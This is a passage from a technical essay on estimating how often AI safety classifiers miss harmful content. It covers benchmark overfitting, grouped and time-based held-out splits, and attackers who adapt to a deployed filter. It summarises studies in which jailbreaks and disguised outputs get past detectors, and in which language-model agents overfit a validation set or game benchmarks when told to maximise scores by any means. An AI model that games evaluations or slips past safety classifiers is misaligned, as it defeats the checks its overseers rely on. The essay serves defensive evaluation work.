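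As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, this evidence can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a cleaner test. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, on which entrants see their scores during the competition, and a private part that determines the final ranking. The split is usually random, so both parts come from the same distribution.

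In 2014, Dwork and colleagues pointed to Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting, and individual cases do exist. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics competition with almost 2,000 participants, in which the team leading the public ranking finished eighth after adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, some with as many as 35,000 submissions, and found that substantial overfitting was unusual. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average differences were within 2 percentage points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but four had very small test sets (one drew its examples from only seven people)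 and the fifth had a non-random split. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, typically of less than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

A percentage point is small for a competition but large for a screening classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%. Choosing the best of ten independent versions made that rate appear to be 0.27%, and choosing the best of 100 would make it appear to be about 0.16%.

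### Why reuse has done so little damage

Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models make many of the same mistakes. They compared 66 models in pairs, counting how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. The average agreement was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made mistakes independently. When models fail on the same images, a lucky sample of test images helps them all, so testing many of them adds less selection bias. At the average accuracy of these models, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. With that correlation, the best of the 100 classifiers in the earlier example would have a measured error rate of about 3.9% instead of 3.3%.

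Arora and Zhang's explanation in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* is based on how briefly a successful model can be described. They imagine an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up, knowing nothing discovered since then. If a message of b bits is enough for the referee to reproduce the model, then at most 2^b models could have resulted from such messages, however many the research community tried. A union bound over those models limits the overfitting to the order of √(b/n).

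Arora and Zhang wrote such descriptions for two well-known ImageNet models. The description of ResNet-152 was 426 bits long if the referee already knew an earlier model, AlexNet, and 729 bits long otherwise. ResNet-152's error on the 50,000 test images was 4.49%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. The bound on its true error was 7.39% with the shorter description and 8.49% with the longer one. These bounds are useful, but the developer's sample is much too small for the method. With 10 misses in 2,000 outputs and a 400-bit description, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 23%.

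Researchers may also pay little attention to most of the scores they see and respond mainly to clear improvements. They would then behave roughly as if they were using the competition leaderboard proposed in *The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt. It publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, which reveals much less about the test set. When Blum and Hardt used this method to recalculate a Kaggle competition's rankings from 1,785 submissions, the results were very close to Kaggle's own. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

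### Language models as developers

Language models now do some of this development work and can run hundreds of rounds. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave agents based on Anthropic's model Claude eight machine-learning tasks. One was to build a reward model, which scores a language model's answers and so resembles an output classifier. The agents saw only their scores on a validation set, and the researchers kept a separate held-out set hidden from them. The two sets of scores stayed close on all eight tasks, over as many as several hundred rounds.

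The researchers tested Arora and Zhang's idea directly. They had a model summarise each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. In another experiment, agents told only whether each new model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. These one-bit answers leave far fewer possible histories to correct for. Bertran and colleagues obtained a Hoeffding margin of at most 4.7 percentage points with 50 queries, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same kind of counting to agents that repeatedly modify themselves, dividing the permitted error among all possible sequences of accepted and rejected changes.

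The good results depended on the agents' behaviour. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a related failure in which a language model searches for better programs and produces code that fits the particular benchmark.

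Detailed feedback makes deliberate overfitting easier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) simulated an attacker who submits thousands of random combinations of two language models to a benchmark and then merges them by majority vote, much like the random guessers above. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the merged system ranked first on the reused examples but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged over four benchmarks. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw per-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. In their theory, the test set needs to grow only with log k for k submissions if the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k once the number of criteria is on the order of log k.

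Developers of screening classifiers usually see this richer feedback because they look at misses and false alarms separately, often for each category of harm and each language. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

### Protection for the original distribution only

If the developer compares versions on validation data, accesses T only through Thresholdout with enough examples for the guarantee to hold, and confirms the winner on a fresh sample, her estimate will be close to the miss rate on D, the distribution that her held-out outputs came from. In the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, every answer has to be close to "the truth", which is an average over that one distribution.

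People trying to evade the deployed classifier change the distribution of content it receives. They learn from the classifier's verdicts without using the held-out set T, so their attempts don't count against B, the budget for queries to T.

Reused benchmarks have shown reassuringly little overfitting, but that record doesn't apply to adaptive adversaries because it comes mostly from researchers who tried similar models and wanted real improvements. Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted once they were given the means and told to, and Allouah and Duchi's attacker succeeded by design. Someone who wants the blocked material also searches deliberately for a classifier's mistakes.

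## How the held-out set is split off, by source, author and date

The traffic a classifier will receive after release does not exist yet, so developers have to hold out some of their existing data to stand in for it. Most pick the items at random, but they can also hold out a whole dataset, every attack of one type, everything by one author, or everything after a certain date. Each method produces a figure called the held-out miss rate, and these figures can differ by a factor of forty.

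Most of the experiments below tested classifiers for users' prompts, not model outputs. People didn't change what they wrote in response to the classifier under test in any of the experiments, so the drops in performance come from ordinary differences between bodies of text.

### What each split imitates

Suppose again that the developer's 2,000 harmful outputs are 20 answers to each of 100 prompts. If she trains on a random 80% of them and tests on the rest, a typical prompt has about 16 answers in the training set and 4 in the test set. The classifier can then do well by recognising the subjects of those 100 prompts. Its test score is a fair estimate for further answers to the same prompts, but probably too optimistic for answers to new ones. To estimate the miss rate on new prompts, she has to use a grouped split, which keeps all 20 answers to a prompt in the same set.

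The same reasoning applies to larger groups:

| What she keeps out of training | The future it imitates |
|---|---|
| Random items | More text from the same sources, in the same proportions |
| All answers to certain prompts | The same kinds of request, with new prompts |
| A whole dataset | Text that another team collects in another format |
| An attack family | A technique that is missing from the training data |
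| Everything by one author | A new person, or a new model, writing the text |
| Everything after a certain date | The next few months, if change continues at its past pace |

Let the data come from K sources with distributions D_1, …, D_K, and let w_k be the share of the data that comes from source k. A random split estimates

w_1 × R_{D_1}(f) + … + w_K × R_{D_K}(f),

which is the expected risk on the old mixture for a classifier f trained on all the sources. The alternative is to leave out one source at a time. This produces K classifiers, where f_{−k} has trained on everything except source k, and estimates

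(1/K) × [R_{D_1}(f_{−1}) + … + R_{D_K}(f_{−K})].

If the K sources were a random sample from a larger population, the leave-one-source-out error would be an unbiased estimate of the risk on a new source from that population, for a classifier trained on K − 1 sources. The relevant sample size is then K, however many items each source contains.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two approaches on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails or other material that a model processes for someone else. The main classifier was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations as the model reads the prompt.

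The study measures performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the twenty scored outputs that illustrated thresholds earlier, the AUC is 0.89, because the harmful output has the higher score in 89 of the 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless output.

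With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and pooled the results, the AUC was 0.912. The share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8%. With three other language models, the AUC was 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 percentage points lower when datasets were left out than in cross-validation.

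For the six datasets with official test sets, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Official test set, with the same dataset in training | Whole dataset left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Mosscap contains only malicious prompts, so its accuracies mean the probe missed 0.5% of them in the ordinary test and 20.6% when it had not been trained on that dataset. Enron contains only harmless emails, and the probe's false alarm rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

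One possible reason for the gap is that the probe had learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies one of them also reveals the label. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

That classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. Fomin also trained the malicious-prompt classifier on these features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j with all the data and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is the smallest value of w_j^(−i)/w_j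 over all i. A retention near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is left out. One feature's weight fell to 3% of its full-data value when a single dataset was left out.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counts these as shortcuts. The percentage depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven attempted remedies, such as reweighting the datasets and removing the directions that best identify them, changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Single-label datasets cannot be the whole explanation either, because the accuracy gap was still 12.5 points among five datasets that mix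 malicious and harmless prompts.

Pooling may account for a little of the drop in AUC. The pooled figure compares scores from 17 different classifiers (one small dataset was merged with another), and a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing for each. The drops in accuracy at a fixed threshold do not have this problem.

The precision of the estimate is also easy to overstate. Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC, which accounts for the choice of prompts but not the choice of datasets. Accuracy on the 17 left-out datasets averages 80.6% and ranges from 42.8% to 99.6%. Treating these as 17 independent results gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for the average, compared with 0.12 points if the 105,000 prompts were independent draws from one source.

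The source of the harmless examples matters too, because developers use them to set the threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. On those prompts, one detector's false alarm rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. After resetting the thresholds on real prompts, they found attack families that a detector mostly missed despite a high AUC. This can happen because AUC averages over all thresholds, while a deployed classifier uses only one.

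### Leaving out an attack family or an author

Leaving out one dataset may still leave a similar one in the training set. Two of Fomin's datasets consist of direct harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of their prompts when the two were left out one at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out together. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, leaving out the whole category instead of one dataset changed the detection rate by one percentage point or less.

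*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which concerns attacks on AI agents rather than harmful content, splits its data in two ways. In the first, every type of attack appears in both training and test data. In the second, each of seven folds excludes a whole attack family from training, along with the harmless sessions from the machines that produced those attacks, because a detector could otherwise get credit for recognising a machine. The paper calls the result of the second design "the deployment-relevant number", which is true only if future attacks differ from the training data about as much as the seven families differ from one another.

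Attack families can differ very little from one another. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. Its developers left out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector still caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. The score would be the same whether the detector had found something common to all such attacks or the four families were simply very similar.

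*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published prompt-injection detectors, with each one's threshold set to give 1% false alarms on a standard benchmark. With those thresholds unchanged, miss rates on different sets of attacks ranged from 1% to 97%. Some of the sets are small, and one has only 60 attacks, but sampling error cannot produce a range that wide.

Error rates also vary with subject matter. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 classifiers on text that language models had written to violate specific safety policies in eight domains. The smaller version of Granite Guardian, among the best overall, missed 10% of the violations in cybersecurity and 45% in code generation.

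An author can also leave traces in a dataset, even if the author is a language model. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) benchmarked 33 safety classifiers and general-purpose models used as classifiers. In an early run, a small model from Mistral came first by a wide margin, detecting about 97% of the harmful prompts. A different Mistral model had written 380 of those prompts. After an unrelated model paraphrased the 380, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially.

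A three-point fall in the detection rate doubles the miss rate, adding about 33 misses on a set of 1,100 harmful prompts, or roughly 9% of the paraphrased ones. If a developer has a model write her harmful examples, her error estimates can therefore be too low for classifiers related to that model. A random split would not reveal this because the same model wrote both parts. With human attackers, the equivalent precaution is to put each person's prompts in only one part, and the Constitutional Classifiers papers describe splits by red-teamer and by attack technique.

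### Public prompts and new prompts

A classifier's training data may include a test set that has been public for years. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector of malicious prompts that scored an F1 of 1 on a test set that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts that were new to all the classifiers compared, the detector did worse than GuardNet's own model, which had an AUC of only 0.747.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten openly available prompt classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The margin of error for 145 prompts is about 8 points, so chance cannot explain the 57-point drop.

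These accuracies combine misses with false alarms, and the two sets have very different mixtures. The public set has about 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, whereas the new set has 135 and 10. Young does not give separate rates for each set, but the published totals confine them to narrow ranges:

| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts blocked, public | Harmful prompts blocked, new |
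|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard did get worse on new prompts, with its miss rate rising from about 10% to between 64% and 71%. LlamaGuard's apparent decline of 26 points is mostly due to the changed proportion of harmful and harmless prompts. It passes nearly everything, so it scores lower on a set with fewer harmless prompts. Young's statement that all the models degraded substantially on new prompts is therefore too strong.

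Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the comparison can't prove it. If contamination were the main explanation, the classifier should also do badly on other prompts it had never seen. Waibl and colleagues tested the same model on 1,100 harmful prompts, about 680 of which were written for their benchmark, by hand or by a language model. It caught 94.9% overall. Even if all its misses were among the 680 new prompts, it caught about 92% of those, so new wording alone does not make it fail.

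The two tests are not quite comparable. Waibl and colleagues included only clear-cut requests and used a strict setting that also counts "controversial" prompts as harmful. But that difference suggests explanations other than contamination. Young notes that the new prompts may be biased towards attack styles expected to succeed, and one of the categories consists of borderline cases. The new prompts are probably both different in kind and harder, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. One way to isolate contamination would be to write fresh prompts by the same procedure that produced the public ones, as Recht and colleagues did with images.

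### Training on the past and testing on the future

Malware researchers ran into the problem of dates years before anyone screened language models. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-examined two well-known Android malware classifiers using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 in ten-fold cross-validation with random folds. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

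Malicious apps come in families of near-copies. A random split puts at least one member of nearly every family into the training set, so the classifier has usually seen a relative of whatever it meets in the test. In real use, new families keep appearing. Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. The malicious and harmless examples in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, much as a prompt classifier can learn to tell datasets apart.
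3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malicious examples.

The third rule matters because F1 depends on the share of test apps that are malicious. One of the classifiers, trained mostly on malicious apps and tested on later apps, had an F1 of 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.94 when 90% were. Its miss rate would have been the same in both tests.

Splitting by date also changed which classifier looked best. With random folds, a third classifier, based on deep learning, did about as well as the better of the first two. Over the two later years it did better, with an average monthly F1 of 0.64 against 0.58. The stable rankings that researchers found on reused test sets therefore may not hold as the data change. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), examines the same biases in malicious Windows programs and PDF files. Malware writers do try to evade commercial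 antivirus products, but presumably few of them were responding to these research classifiers.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on prompt classifiers. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the following nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

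They then tried weekly retraining without any new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, the team added these to the training set as if the labels were correct, and a newly trained detector took over for the next week. With thresholds set to give 0.1% false alarms, the miss rates over the whole period were:

| Detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 4.2% |
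| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3% |

A detector can train itself this way only if each week's jailbreaks resemble earlier ones closely enough for it to label them correctly. It also needs enough human labels to start with. With one week of human labels instead of a month's, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly less than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained.

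Much of the drift in this dataset is simulated. The team made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing at random from only 76 templates, taken from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and pairing them with harmful requests from other collections. A template enters the data on the day its vote total peaked, and its chance of being drawn after that depends on its votes or on how fast they were rising. The dates therefore reflect when a template was popular on one website, not when people sent these prompts to a model.

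Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not design jailbreaks to get around it. The votes probably reflect some adaptation to the companies' models, though not to the detector, since companies were training their models to resist well-known jailbreaks and users moved on to others. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% therefore measures how quickly a detector goes out of date when nobody is trying to defeat it.

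Drift of this kind is gradual, so a recent test set should be a better guide to near-future error than an old one. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) provides some support from language models trained on text from different years. It compares each model's loss on a given year's text with the loss of a model trained on that year's text. The difference grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test text, and was larger when the training text was older than the test text. Holding out the latest month will usually give a more realistic estimate than holding out a random sample of the whole year, although one month may contain too few harmful examples to measure a low miss rate.

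### Attacks unlike anything in the data

The self-trained detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* missed 0.3% of jailbreaks in a strict time-ordered test. Piet and colleagues then gave it jailbreaks from two automated methods absent from their dataset. Among those that led a model to produce harmful output, it caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. A second system, which checks whether a suspected jailbreak makes a model answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. At a 1% false alarm rate, that system missed 4.1% of the effective jailbreaks in the original data. Anyone choosing between the two by the time-ordered test would therefore have picked the detector that did far worse on the new methods.

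The time-ordered test could not have predicted this, because people wrote all the jailbreaks in the dataset by hand. Leaving out an attack family has the same limitation, since the developer can leave out only families she has already collected. Once she measures the miss rate on a family, she will normally add it to the training set for the final classifier, which makes that family less of a threat. Her estimate is then informative about the next unknown family only if that family resembles the known ones as much as they resemble one another.

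That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary change, such as a new group of customers or a gradual turnover of popular jailbreaks. It is much less reasonable for an adaptive adversary, who does not pick the next technique at random from a population. Fomin makes the same distinction, noting that leaving out datasets measures performance under a static shift, and that a classifier that loses little accuracy in that test may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

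## Attack traffic that changes in response to the classifier

Holding out a dataset, an attack family or the latest month of data tests a classifier on text that differs from its training data for reasons unrelated to the classifier. After release, the text also changes because of the classifier. People whose requests are blocked may reword them, share a version that worked, or give up, and each of these responses changes what the classifier has to screen next.

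### An unbiased estimate of the wrong quantity

Write D0 for the distribution of harmful outputs before release, and D(f) for the distribution that arises once the developer has deployed the classifier f and people have responded to it. Her held-out set T comes from D0. If the other three premises hold, the average of R_T(f) over repeated samples is R_{D0}(f), and nothing the public does after release can change that. What she needs to know, however, is the deployed risk:

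R_{D(f)}(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from D(f).

The held-out estimate is still unbiased for R_{D0}(f), but the quantity of interest is now R_{D(f)}(f). The classifier f appears twice in the second expression because it makes the mistakes and also influences which cases arrive.

Suppose that harmful outputs take two forms, plain and disguised, and that the classifier misses far more of the disguised ones:

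| Form | Miss rate | Share before release | Share after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2% | 95% | 40% |
| Disguised | 6.2% | 5% | 60% |
| Overall miss rate | | 0.5% | 3.8% |

Before release, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 6.2% = 0.5%. Afterwards it is 0.40 × 0.2% + 0.60 × 6.2% = 3.8%. Of the next 10,000 harmful outputs, about 380 will get through instead of 50, although the classifier's weights, threshold and miss rate on each form are unchanged. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes this kind of response, in which a model's release changes the shares of two groups but not the groups themselves.

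If the developer could forecast the new shares, she could reweight her old results. Her 2,000 held-out outputs would include about 100 disguised ones, which would account for about six of the ten misses. Giving the disguised outputs a weight of 60% gives an estimate of 3.7%, which is close to the truth. But 100 disguised outputs, though enough for the old mixture, are too few to estimate the new miss rate precisely. The exact 95% interval for 6 misses in 100 is 2.2% to 12.6%, so the deployed miss rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 7.6%.

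### How far the miss rate can move

There is a general limit on the gap between the two risks. Let p0(z) be the probability of a case z under D0 and p_f(z) its probability under D(f). Then

R_{D(f)}(f) − R_{D0}(f) = sum over all z of loss(z) × (p_f(z) − p0(z)).

The loss is between 0 and 1. Dropping the cases that became less common can only increase the sum, and so can replacing the loss on the remaining cases with 1. What is left is the total probability gained by the cases that became more common. This is the total variation distance, TV(D0, D(f)), the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The same argument works in the opposite direction, so

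|R_{D(f)}(f) − R_{D0}(f)| ≤ TV(D0, D(f)).

In the example, the share of plain outputs falls by 55 percentage points and the share of disguised outputs rises by the same amount. The bound therefore allows the miss rate to rise by up to 55 points, but it actually rises by 3.3. The actual rise is the share that moved times the difference between the miss rates for disguised and plain outputs, 0.55 × (6.2% − 0.2%). The bound replaces that 6-point difference with 100 points because it has to cover a classifier that misses every disguised output and no plain ones.

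Such a classifier is possible. In the earlier example, the classifier never catches one kind of output, which grows from 0.5% to 50% of harmful outputs, and the distance and the gap are both 49.5 points. A tighter bound therefore needs information about where the classifier makes its mistakes.

Adding the sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound on the deployed risk with two margins, one for the finite sample and one for the attackers' response to the classifier. The developer cannot calculate the second margin before release because it depends on D(f), the distribution of traffic after classifier f is deployed.

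### Forms that did not exist before release

Now suppose people invent a third form that has zero probability under D0, and it grows to a fifth of harmful outputs while the other two keep the same proportions relative to each other. If the classifier misses a share q of the new form, its deployed miss rate is 0.8 × 3.8% + 0.2 × q. This rate is 3.0% if the classifier catches every instance of the new form and 23.0% if it catches none.

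The held-out set provides no information about q. Two classifiers could give the same verdicts on everything D0 can produce, and so have the same held-out results, while one catches all of the new form and the other misses all of it. Even two million outputs from D0 would not show which classifier catches it.

A form that is rare in D0, rather than absent from it, is a smaller problem. If one harmful output in 10,000 has that form, a set of 2,000 harmful outputs has an 82% chance of containing no examples, but a large enough sample will include some.

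### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of models that affect the data they are used on. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In the notation of performative prediction, a vector of parameters θ specifies the model, and a distribution map D(·) assigns to each θ the distribution that results from deploying it. A model's performative risk, or deployed risk, is its expected loss on the distribution that its own deployment produces. The map can represent any mechanism by which deployment changes the data, including a spammer's calculation or a driver's choice of route.

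They measure the strength of the response by its sensitivity. A map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

The distance between distributions here is the earth mover's distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far. Slightly rewording every output therefore counts for less than completely rewriting every output. If ε is 0, the attack traffic doesn't change in response to the classifier, and ordinary held-out testing works.

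The theory distinguishes a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest deployed risk of any model, from a performatively stable model, which is the best model for the distribution that its own deployment creates. Retraining a stable model on its own traffic would therefore produce the same model again.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the stable and optimal values with a biased coin. The model takes a feature X, either +1 or −1, and predicts that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, where the last term is the effect of the prediction. Without that term, the best θ would be 0.2. The stable value is 0.25, since 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. The optimal value is 1/3, because a prediction further from 1/2 also makes the coin more predictable. The expected squared error is 0.188 at the stable value and 0.183 at the optimal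 one.

### When repeated retraining settles down

A developer who notices that her traffic has changed will usually retrain on the new traffic, deploy the result and repeat. Each new version has the original problem. Testing it on traffic collected under the old version estimates R_{D(f_old)}(f_new), but deploying it may change the traffic again. This problem disappears only when retraining stops changing the classifier.

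Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

1. The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, with curvature of at least γ. Each distribution then has one best model, and the loss rises quickly on every side of it.
2. The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.
3. The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β.

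The proof compares two starting models. By the definition of sensitivity, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. This difference changes the slope of the expected loss by at most β times its size, and because of the curvature, the best model moves by at most the change in slope divided by γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds bring the developer's model about a thousand times closer to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the three conditions is dropped, retraining may never converge.

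Under related conditions, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. Retraining therefore produces a nearly optimal model if the public's response is weak. Large neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, so the theorem applies more readily to a linear probe with a suitable penalty than to a classifier trained end to end.

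*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining can also converge in some cases where outcomes respond strongly to the deployed model. In the paper's basic setup, the average outcome for a case is a stable part, which does not depend on the deployed model, plus b times that model's prediction. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions converges whenever |b| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for any b.

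Deploying a classifier does not change whether a given output is harmful, so b is 0 for screening. Hardt's formula then implies that a single round of unpenalised retraining finds the right answer, provided the learner has unlimited data and can fit every case separately. The formula also requires the old and new distributions to have the same support, meaning that any kind of case possible under one is possible under the other, and a newly invented form violates that requirement.

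### Spam filters and strategic classification

Before the general theory existed, spam researchers had modelled people who alter their messages to get past a filter. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) noted that methods for data that drift over time do not allow for drift that depends on the classifier. They treated filtering as a game in which the spammer changes a message if the cost of getting it past the filter is less than the value of having it delivered, and senders of innocent mail change nothing.

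They tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a mailing list, using ten-fold cross-validation and three assumptions about what changes cost the spammer. The standard filter ignores the spammer's response, while the adversary-aware filter anticipates it. These are their counts when a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss:

| Spammer's response | Standard filter: spam missed | Standard filter: false alarms | Adversary-aware filter: spam missed | Adversary-aware filter: false alarms |
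|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| First cost assumption | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Second cost assumption | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Third cost assumption | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

The standard filter missed 19.5% of spam in cross-validation on the original messages, and between 85% and 100% after the simulated spammer responded. Dalvi and colleagues also tested filters trained on the mailing list on a different collection of email, where they did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection. An ordinary change of dataset therefore did far less harm than a deliberate response. However, the simulated spammer had complete information about the filter, and the adversary-aware filter was given the spammer's costs, so the table shows two extremes.

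Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) gave the problem a general form in *Strategic Classification*, as a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). He values acceptance at +1 and rejection at −1, so he makes the change only if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2. Jury wants the verdict to be correct for the original x. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. Its equilibrium is Jury's best choice given how Contestant will respond, and Perdomo and colleagues point out that this is the same as a performatively optimal classifier.

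To sample from D(f) in this model, one draws a case from the old distribution and replaces it with the person's best response to f. A developer who knew the costs could therefore still get an unbiased estimate of the deployed risk from her old held-out set by applying the response to each example and averaging the losses. She would need a correct account of how people behave instead of premise 1. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying several models in the real world, so experiments in this field use assumed responses.

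Anticipating the response can be as simple as lowering the threshold. Suppose that harmful outputs score between 8 and 10 and harmless ones between 0 and 8, and that people will accept the cost of lowering a score by less than 2 points. A threshold of 8 separates the original outputs perfectly, but people could get any harmful output scoring below 10 past it. With a threshold of 6, no harmful output can get through. Hardt and colleagues proved that shifting the threshold in this way comes close to the best possible result for separable costs, which depend on a value for the starting point and a value for the end point. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. For this reason, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) considers local optima in strategic classification.

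The lower threshold classifies everyone correctly only if harmless users also make the effort to lower their outputs' scores. Otherwise, if harmless scores are spread evenly from 0 to 8, the classifier will block the quarter of harmless outputs that score between 6 and 8.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set the cost of each change by guessing how much revenue a spammer would lose, since a message altered too far no longer serves its purpose. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a small amount of simulated gaming and the cost function was partly wrong. People who want harmful content from a language model face a similar constraint, because an answer that gets past the classifier is useless to them if it no longer contains the information they wanted.

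### When everyone switches at once

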